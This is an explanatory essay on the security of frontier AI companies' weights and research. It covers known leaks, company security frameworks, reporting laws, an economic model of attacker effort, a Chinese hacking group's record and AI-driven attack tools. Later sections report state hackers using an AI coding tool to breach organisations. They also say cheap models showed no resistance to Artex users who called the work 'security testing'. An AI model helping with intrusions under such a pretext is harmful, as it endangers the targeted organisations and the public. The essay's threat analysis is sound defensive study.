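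No theft of unreleased weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is publicly known. The nearest cases involved a smaller company or weights that the owner had already given to outsiders. In October 2022 hackers stole the code and image-generating models of NovelAI, a small American company. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with researchers. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Mistral had put a watermark in that copy.

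Each of these cases became public because somebody posted the files online, which a silent thief would not do.

In a report reposted by the security blog CyberDudeBivash (2026), Google's threat intelligence team said it had not observed direct attacks on leading models or generative AI products by the most persistent hacking groups, which are largely state-backed. Google can see attacks on its own services and on many customers, so this is some evidence that such attacks were not happening. However, an attack on a model is different from a break-in at the company that owns it. If the group that stole government email through Microsoft's cloud had also read an AI researcher's mail, that would not have been an attack on a model.

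### What the companies say they can stop

Anthropic describes the attackers it has in mind more precisely than OpenAI or Google DeepMind does. In May 2025 it adopted the ASL-3 security standard, which includes the limits on outgoing data described earlier. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out these standards, lists the attackers that ASL-3 should stop and those it doesn't need to stop.

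OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It requires strong security controls for any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as biology. It lists kinds of control, including access management, monitoring and independent audits, but does not match them to a RAND level or name a class of attacker they should stop. For models at its highest level, "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

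Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for each dangerous ability.

| Company | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it excludes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar means, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights |
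| OpenAI | Not specified by class | Not specified by class |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, SL4 for models that automate it | Attackers above the recommended level, including the top-priority state operations that SL5 addresses |

For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, Google DeepMind therefore recommends protection against individual professional hackers, a lower standard than Anthropic's. Its actual defences may be much stronger, since Thiergart observed in 2025 that most people regard Google as a leader in security. Google DeepMind presents its security levels as advice for the whole industry, arguing that one company's precautions achieve little if thieves can take a similar model from another.

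When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it noted RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. It also set a goal of keeping central records of its important development work and using AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff. Such records could help it notice insiders whom its ASL-3 protections are not designed to stop.

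Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's commitments mainly cover model weights and might not have applied to the documents Ding took, or to messages like those stolen from OpenAI's forum. None of the three companies sets a public target for how quickly it should notice a theft, so an outsider cannot use their published commitments to estimate the chance of detection.

### A report that leading companies are near SL3

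On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the leading AI companies are at or just below SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and most insiders. Reuters summarised the report in *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, published by The Jerusalem Post, but could not verify it. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

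According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the Financial Times report cited security reviews and so rests on more than personal impressions. Without seeing those reviews, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers attacked the companies' systems or only checked a list of measures against RAND's requirements. A company can have every SL3 measure in place and still fail to act on an alarm, as the American government organisation did in CISA's 2026 test.

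The two anonymous sources' claim agrees with what is already public, though it would be weak evidence alone. Anthropic's policy excludes the state operations that SL4 and SL5 address. In May 2025, Thiergart placed most leading companies between SL2 and SL3, but thought that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4 measures and that some others were much further behind.

If both estimates are right, the leading companies have gained at most about one level in 18 months. The comparison is rough, because Thiergart judged informally and considered a wider group of companies. During the same period the models became far better at hacking and research, which made them more attractive to steal.

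### Who would have to be told

OpenAI could keep the 2023 theft private because no rule clearly required it to tell anyone. Newer rules cover some thefts, with large gaps.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most heavily trained models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers a theft has no duty to report it under this rule if nobody was hurt. The law also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

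The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, even if no one was injured. The office does not have to tell the public. Signatories also agree to define which attackers their security should stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

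Both rules focus on models. A theft of training methods or research messages would probably fall outside SB 53, and the European code would cover it only if officials accepted it as a serious breach involving a model. In the United States, publicly traded companies have a broader duty to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. That duty applies to Google's parent, Alphabet, but the company itself makes the first judgement about what is material.

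A third arrangement relies on outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

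A duty to report covers only the thefts that a company notices. Suppose a company notices 30% of thefts. If it voluntarily reports one in five of those, the authorities hear of 6% of all thefts. A law that made it report every theft it noticed would raise that to 30%. An official who thought there was a 20% chance of a theft, and then heard nothing, would lower that estimate to 19% without the law and 15% with it. Silence would be strong reassurance only if the company noticed most thefts as well as reporting them.

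Auditors could help companies notice a larger share of thefts. They could check how long a company keeps its logs and who reads the alerts, and they could stage a theft of dummy weights or research files without warning the security staff.

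## Why valuable targets are breached, and when they are not

People usually expect valuable targets to be breached eventually because a determined attacker can always pay for another attempt. That reasoning depends on several conditions, which a small economic model makes easier to see. The model is illustrative, because nobody has measured its quantities for a real AI company.

### How much an attacker should spend

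Let *V* be the value of the data to the attacker and *x* the amount the attacker spends. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability

1 − *e*^(−*x*/*s*),

where *e* is about 2.718 and *s* is a sum of money that measures how expensive the defence makes an attack. An attacker who spends exactly *s* has a 63% chance of success. Every further 0.69*s* halves the remaining chance of failure, so the first dollars achieve the most.

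The attacker's expected profit is *V*(1 − *e*^(−*x*/*s*)) − *x*. It is highest when one more dollar of effort adds exactly one dollar of expected gain, which happens when

*x* = *s* ln(*V*/*s*).

With that effort, the chance of success is 1 − *s*/*V*. If *V* is no larger than *s*, even the first dollar spent returns less than a dollar, so no attack is profitable.

| Value to the attacker | Best effort | Chance of success | Expected profit |
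|---|---|---|---|
| *s* or less | Nothing | – | – |
| 2*s* | 0.69*s* | 50% | 0.31*s* |
| 10*s* | 2.3*s* | 90% | 6.7*s* |
| 100*s* | 4.6*s* | 99% | 94*s* |

If *s* is $10 million, an attacker would spend $6.9 million to steal data worth $20 million and have a 50% chance of success. For data worth $100 million, an attacker would spend $23 million and have a 90% chance. Doubling *s* would remove the first attacker's reason to attack, but would lower the second attacker's chance only to 80%.

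The attacker must also be able to afford the best effort. If *s* is $10 million, an attacker with the $1 million budget of RAND's OC3 class has only a 10% chance of success, however valuable the data is, compared with 63% for an OC4 operation with $10 million.

*V* should count only what the attacker gains over the next-best option. Suppose a rival could get 85% of a model's usefulness through distillation or by waiting for a similar open model. Stealing weights worth 10*s* would then gain the rival only 1.5*s*, and the best attack would succeed a third of the time. Some valuable data may therefore be safe because attackers have an easier way to get most of its value.

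Fear of sanctions or retaliation works like a fixed deduction from the attacker's expected gain, applied whether or not the attack succeeds. A deduction of 0.4*s* would deter the attacker in the second row of the table, who expects to gain 0.31*s*, but would hardly matter to the attacker in the third row.

The formula also assumes that enough effort always succeeds, which is part of the claim under test. A defence that usually leaves no usable way in would cap the attacker's chance of success. With a cap of 30%, an attacker who values the data at 10*s* would spend 1.1*s* and succeed 20% of the time, and the chance could never exceed 30%, however valuable the data. RAND's experts disagreed about whether any defence can impose such a cap on the most capable states.

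### Repeated attempts

Attackers can fail and come back. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

After 60 attempts it is 95%.

Attempts on the same organisation are seldom independent. Suppose half of all organisations have a weakness that gives each attempt a 10% chance of success, and the other half cannot be breached. A single attempt on a randomly chosen organisation has a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts on it succeeds is only 44%, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%. A failed attempt can also warn the defender. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, an attacker whose first attempt has a 5% chance has about a 10% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited attempts.

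Attackers also learn from failures, and time can work in their favour. Twenty deceptive emails sent in one week all face the same defences. Over ten years, a target's software, staff and flaws change, so twenty attempts spread across that period are closer to independent chances of success.

### Who is worth a targeted attack

Herley, the Microsoft researcher who studied untestable security claims, had earlier asked why most people escape harm online despite poor security. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), he separated attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. Sending a fraudulent email to a million people costs little more than sending it to a thousand. An attack that needs a person's time for each victim reaches far fewer people, so each victim has to be worth much more.

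A targeted attacker therefore needs value that is highly concentrated and easy to see. Wealth and fame have both properties. Herley concluded that most people never face an attack that takes individual effort. A weak password can go unguessed for years because nobody has a reason to try.

Leading AI companies are the opposite of Herley's ordinary user, because only a few companies have the best models and they advertise what those models can do. The long history of safety among ordinary internet users therefore gives these companies little reason to think they are safe.

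### Why a company may spend too little

How much a company should spend on security is a separate question from how much an attacker should spend on breaking in. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, gave a well-known answer in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let *v* be the chance of a breach without further spending, *L* the company's loss if one happens, and *S*(*z*) the chance of a breach after the company spends *z*. The company's net benefit is

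(*v* − *S*(*z*))*L* − *z*.

Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of curves for *S*(*z*), in which each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. If a theft would cost a company $1 billion and has a 20% chance of happening, the expected loss is $200 million and the company should spend at most about $74 million to prevent it. Jan Willemson later constructed other curves for which the best amount is higher, so the 37% limit does not apply to every kind of defence.

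*L* counts only the company's own loss. A foreign state may value the same data much more, for military use or to build up a national industry. Gordon and Loeb's model does not include an attacker who responds to that value.

In the attack model, raising *s* by a dollar lowers the chance of a breach by 1/*V*, which saves the company *L*/*V* in expected losses. Suppose the theft would cost the company $1 billion (*L*) and the data is worth $5 billion to the state (*V*). Each dollar added to the attacker's costs then saves the company only 20 cents. If adding that dollar costs the company 50 cents, it loses money by improving its defences. If the attacker were instead a competitor who valued the data at $1 billion, the same 50 cents would save the company a dollar.

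A profit-seeking company could therefore stop at defences that keep out criminals and competitors. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard stops at about that point and does not cover state programmes that target the company specifically. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the limit. The calculation would change if a theft threatened the company's survival or its government contracts, because *L* would be larger.

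The theft may also cause losses outside the company. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model in 2015 and found that counting these losses raises optimal security spending by at most 37% of the expected loss to others. If the same theft would cost the rest of society $4 billion, the most worth spending rises from $74 million to $368 million. The company has no financial reason to pay the difference unless a law, a customer or a subsidy gives it one.

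### Eight years of attacks by QTFY

Testing these ideas requires a record of failed attacks, which victims seldom publish. Investigators who study an attacker's equipment can see failures as well as successes. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), an American military unit, contains such a record.

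The agencies attribute QTFY to Nanjing Xinjiuwei, a private Chinese company founded in 2018 that does business with units of China's Ministry of State Security. The group built QScan, which searches the internet for vulnerable systems and tries to break into them with more than 200 ready-made exploits. On one day in 2024, QScan processed over two million tasks. Another product, QTRouter, hid the origin of attacks by sending traffic through hijacked household devices and commercial services.

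The August 2026 advisory includes a timeline of 23 entries, eight of them marked as unsuccessful. Several others list an exploit the group used but not the result. The agencies call the timeline a sample, so it does not give a success rate, but some targets appear more than once. Defense One's *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies*, which draws on court records, adds some of the results.

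| Target | First listed attempt | Later listed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 2018, unsuccessful | 2024, access to three of its laboratories |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 2020, unsuccessful | 2024, access to two of its agencies |
| American election systems | 2019, unsuccessful | 2026, unsuccessful |
| NASA | 2019, failed because NASA had already fixed the flaw | – |
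| US Senate | 2026, unsuccessful | – |

The first two rows fit the argument from persistence. In 2018 and 2020, QTFY scanned the departments' networks for weaknesses and failed to get in. In September 2024, it used zero-days in an Ivanti product against three Energy Department laboratories and two health agencies. Finding or buying a zero-day usually costs much more than scanning for known flaws, so QTFY probably invested more when it succeeded.

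The evidence is weaker than that sequence suggests. The laboratories may run networks separate from the one that QTFY scanned in 2018, and the timeline does not show how often the group tried in between. The group also used the same flaws against a maker of security devices. In May 2024, soon after a flaw in Check Point equipment became public, it stole data from more than 300 organisations. It seems to have been looking for anyone who used a vulnerable product. QTFY may have listed organisations as targets because they were valuable, then breached whichever ones the flaw available at the time exposed.

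According to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026), QTFY also kept a database of nearly a decade of scan results, which it could search when a new flaw appeared. An unsuccessful scan in 2018 could therefore help with an attack years later if the organisation still used the same equipment. This is another way in which attempts are not independent of one another, and it favours the attacker.

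The eight failures are consistent with the claim that valuable targets fall to capable attackers. QScan spent very little on each target, and under the model, a cheap attempt usually fails. An attack that costs 0.05*s*, for example, succeeds about 5% of the time. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether other groups tried harder against the Senate or the election systems.

Press coverage made the hackers look more successful than the agencies' advisory did. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* opens with the use of the tools to "breach multiple federal agencies", then lists the Senate among the targets and refers to an attack on it in 2026. A reader could easily conclude that the hackers got into the Senate, and a tally of breaches built from headlines could count it as a success for them. The advisory describes the same attack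 as a scan followed by a failed attempt to gain access. The investigators are the better authority on the result, although they can only mean that they saw no sign of access.

The case also shows how attackers share costs. Lumen, a telecoms company that tracked the network for about a year, called its operator an "infrastructure quartermaster" because it supplied other Chinese hackers with a ready-made service. Customers don't have to build their own scanners or hide their own traffic, so *s* is lower for every target they attack. The FBI disabled both products in August by seizing internet domains they needed. Uren expects China to rebuild, because one related network has more than doubled in size since an American operation against its sister network in late 2023.

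### The case for avoidable error

Many investigators would explain successful attacks more simply, as the result of an avoidable mistake by the victim. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the theft of email through Microsoft's cloud should never have happened and that the company's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers had security controls Microsoft lacked. Those providers hold similarly valuable data, so value alone cannot explain why Microsoft was the one that failed.

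Mandiant concluded from its 2025 investigations that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. NASA's experience in 2019 supports this view, since installing one update defeated a state-backed group's attempt to breach the agency. If avoidable errors cause most breaches, a careful organisation could stay safe without matching a state's budget.

Mandiant's own figures also include evidence against this view. It estimates that, on average, attackers now begin to exploit a flaw seven days before the maker releases a fix. An organisation that installs every update on the day it appears would still be exposed for that week. A few flaws exploited secretly for months could account for much of the average, so the estimate does not mean that attackers exploit most flaws before a fix is released.

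A mistake that is easy to avoid in one place can also be very hard to avoid everywhere. Suppose a large company has 2,000 places where someone could make a serious mistake, such as failing to cancel an old key, and has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of making no mistakes is only about 14%. An attacker with enough time can look for a mistake, and investigators will later be right to call it preventable.

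Ordinary errors and an attacker's determination can both explain the same breach, and in the model an error is something that lowers *s*. If errors are the main cause, removing them should prevent most breaches. If determination is the main cause, attackers should respond to better security by switching to more expensive methods, and still succeed fairly often. QTFY's zero-days point towards determination and NASA's update towards error. Which explanation fits also depends on the attacker, because a group that searches the whole internet for one known flaw can move on to another victim, whereas a state that wants one company's AI model cannot.

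### Valuable targets with no known breach

Some valuable targets have no known breach. The creator of Bitcoin, known only as Satoshi Nakamoto, is thought to control about 1.1 million coins, worth tens of billions of dollars. Anyone who obtained the secret keys could take the coins, but the public ledger would show the transfer immediately. By late 2025 nobody had moved them. The absence of a known theft is therefore much better evidence that nothing was stolen than it would be for an AI company.

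Exchanges that hold customers' coins have a worse record. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. They compromised a developer's computer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software, then altered what Bybit's staff saw when approving a transfer. Bybit kept the coins in a wallet meant to be safer than its everyday ones, but staff still had to use it for business.

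This difference suggests that whether a target is breached depends on how it is used as well as on its value. Satoshi's keys may be lost, in which case a thief has no one to deceive and would have to break the cryptography. The main key for the internet's domain name system also has no known theft. Its custodians keep it in special hardware at two guarded sites and use it only a few times a year. An AI company could treat unreleased weights somewhat like that key, but not the weights of a model that answers customers' questions all day, because that model has to run on thousands of connected machines.

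Counting such cases is difficult because the public record distorts both successes and failures. Suppose capable attackers try to rob 100 valuable targets and succeed against 40. The victims discover 30 of the thefts, and 15 of those become public. Of the 60 failed attacks, only three become public. The published cases would then show 15 successes and three failures, a success rate of 83% rather than the true 40%. Someone who assumed that every organisation without a known breach was secure would count 85 secure organisations, although attackers had robbed 25 of them.

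People also tend to notice a target's value after it is breached. Few outsiders had heard of Mixpanel before an attacker copied data about OpenAI's customers from it. A list of famous breaches therefore overstates how strongly a target's value is linked to an attack's success. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to list the valuable targets before checking which ones were breached.

Evidence from the attacker's side can reduce these errors. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports that in 2025 suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into several of them. Anthropic could count the failures because the attackers were using its product. If "several" means between three and six, the campaign succeeded against 10% to 20%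 of its targets, so success was far from inevitable. But the hackers were dividing their effort among about 30 targets, and they might have put much more into one they wanted badly enough.

### How AI lowers the cost of an attack

Attacks were becoming easier to organise before AI agents could carry them out. In many criminal attacks, one group breaks in and another takes over, so the second group does not need the skills to break in. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software in advance.

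AI agents extend this to people with few skills. Artex, the best known of the new tools, directs a language model through the stages of an attack. A user describes a goal in plain language, and the tool's agents choose and run the commands. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, released it in August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). He later took the code down and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, but copies still circulate. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet.

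The FBI reported that some attackers using Artex went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Most users ran it on cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which showed no observable resistance when users described the work as security testing. Amazon found groups that used Artex to steal passwords and keys for AI services, then ran further thefts on the stolen access, so their computing cost per attack fell almost to nothing.

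The attack model shows who is most exposed when costs fall. Suppose, for illustration, that AI cuts *s* to a tenth of its former level.

| Value to the attacker, in terms of the old *s* | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05*s* | No attack | No attack |
| 0.5*s* | No attack | 80% |
| 2*s* | 50% | 95% |
| 10*s* | 90% | 99% |

Cheaper attacks raise the risk most for targets that were previously not worth attacking. The most valuable targets were already in serious danger, so their risk rises less. In Herley's terms, agents turn some attacks that needed a person's attention for each victim into attacks that anyone can run in bulk.

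An AI company's smaller partners and suppliers, such as Mercor, are probably in that middle group. The FBI warned that Artex is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, and that Artex's agents can trace trust relationships between organisations to reach a weak supplier.

Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) that an attacker now needs only intent to succeed. He also said that these tools have found no new kinds of flaw and that defenders know how to stop them. Both remarks can be true if many organisations have not applied what defenders know.

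### Breaches at the CIA and the FBI

In December 2026, American officials told The New York Times that hackers tied to China had probably used Artex to breach several government networks (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The likely victims included a system used by the CIA, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

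This is weaker evidence that valuable targets get breached than it first appears. The CIA system was an unclassified one for analysing openly available information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), although a Jerusalem Post headline called the breached systems classified. The CIA is among the most valuable targets in the world, but this system probably held few of its most valuable secrets. The Times also reported that the significance of the breaches was unclear. An AI company likewise has systems of very different value, and a break-in at the least protected one is weak evidence about whether the servers that hold its weights could be breached.

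Avoidable error could also explain the breaches. Artex typically tries exploits for known flaws that the victim has not fixed. If one of those let the hackers in, a prompt update might have kept them out. Constantin does not identify the flaws the hackers used against the agencies.

Artex may be a poor tool for a silent theft. It makes many attempts, which set off alarms, though defenders struggle to keep up with them. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops hacking tools, told Nextgov/FCW that Artex's users give up stealth and depth for speed. But Amazon executives said attackers can move quickly and blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*).

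Faster attacks therefore make the defenders' reaction time more important. The water utility in CISA's 2026 test reacted soon enough to interrupt even a three-hour attack, but the government organisation would not have stopped a much slower one.

The American incidents that CISA reported in December affected federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were involved (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). A year earlier, Mandiant had not regarded AI as the direct cause of breaches in its 2025 investigations.

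### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attack on a well-maintained target may need a zero-day and a working exploit for it. AI could make either easier to obtain. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

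Making exploits easier to write mainly threatens organisations that are slow to install updates, because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. If writing a working exploit takes hours instead of weeks, organisations have almost no time to install an update before attackers can use the flaw. Making new flaws easier to find would be worse for leading AI companies, because attackers could then find zero-days in fully updated software. Epoch AI's review was therefore more alarming for the typical organisation than for one that already installs updates quickly.

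That review is six months old and covers one model. Later evidence suggests that some attackers are doing more than running old exploits faster. In November, Google reported that an AI framework had turned flaws into working attacks by itself in real intrusions (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). Two weeks later, CISA said that such frameworks change neither the techniques attackers use nor the flaws they target. The two statements are compatible if agents now write exploits for familiar kinds of flaw, in which case the main change is still in the cost of an attack.

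### What defenders gain from the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find flaws too, and they have some advantages. A software maker has the source code and can search it before release. When it fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits, whereas an attacker has to break into each organisation separately. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected organisations so they could secure their software before others had a comparable model.

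Searching first helps only if the search is thorough. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and the maker and an attacker each have a 90% chance of finding any given flaw. If their searches are independent, the maker misses about 10 flaws and the attacker finds about nine of those. If the maker's chance rises to 99%, the attacker would find about one flaw that the maker missed, which may still be enough for a breach. Makers and attackers who use the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, and that overlap favours whoever searches first.

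A fix also has to reach the organisations that need it. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported. He expects AI to uncover many hidden flaws in quick succession, and each will need an update. An organisation that takes a month to install updates could be more exposed during the wave than before it, because every fix also shows attackers where a flaw is. The benefit comes later, if developers fix old flaws faster than new code adds more.

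The NCSC warned that AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers, according to Futurescot. It also described a plan for defenders to use some AI agents to search for weaknesses and others to detect and contain intruders at machine speed. The plan's success would depend on whether an organisation lets an agent disconnect a computer without waiting for a person.

Leading AI companies are better placed than most to use these defences. They have skilled engineers, enough money to replace weak systems, and access to the strongest models before anyone else. But their software changes constantly, which adds new flaws, and the agents that write and test it need access to valuable data. An attacker who took control of such an agent would gain that access.

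In the model, if a defence doubles the attacker's work but AI makes that work ten times cheaper, *s* falls to a fifth of its old level. For data worth ten times the old *s*, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 90% to 98%. To keep it at 90%, the company would have to make attacks take ten times as much work. Some defences can do that, such as disconnecting a server from the internet, because they remove a route of attack instead of slowing it down.
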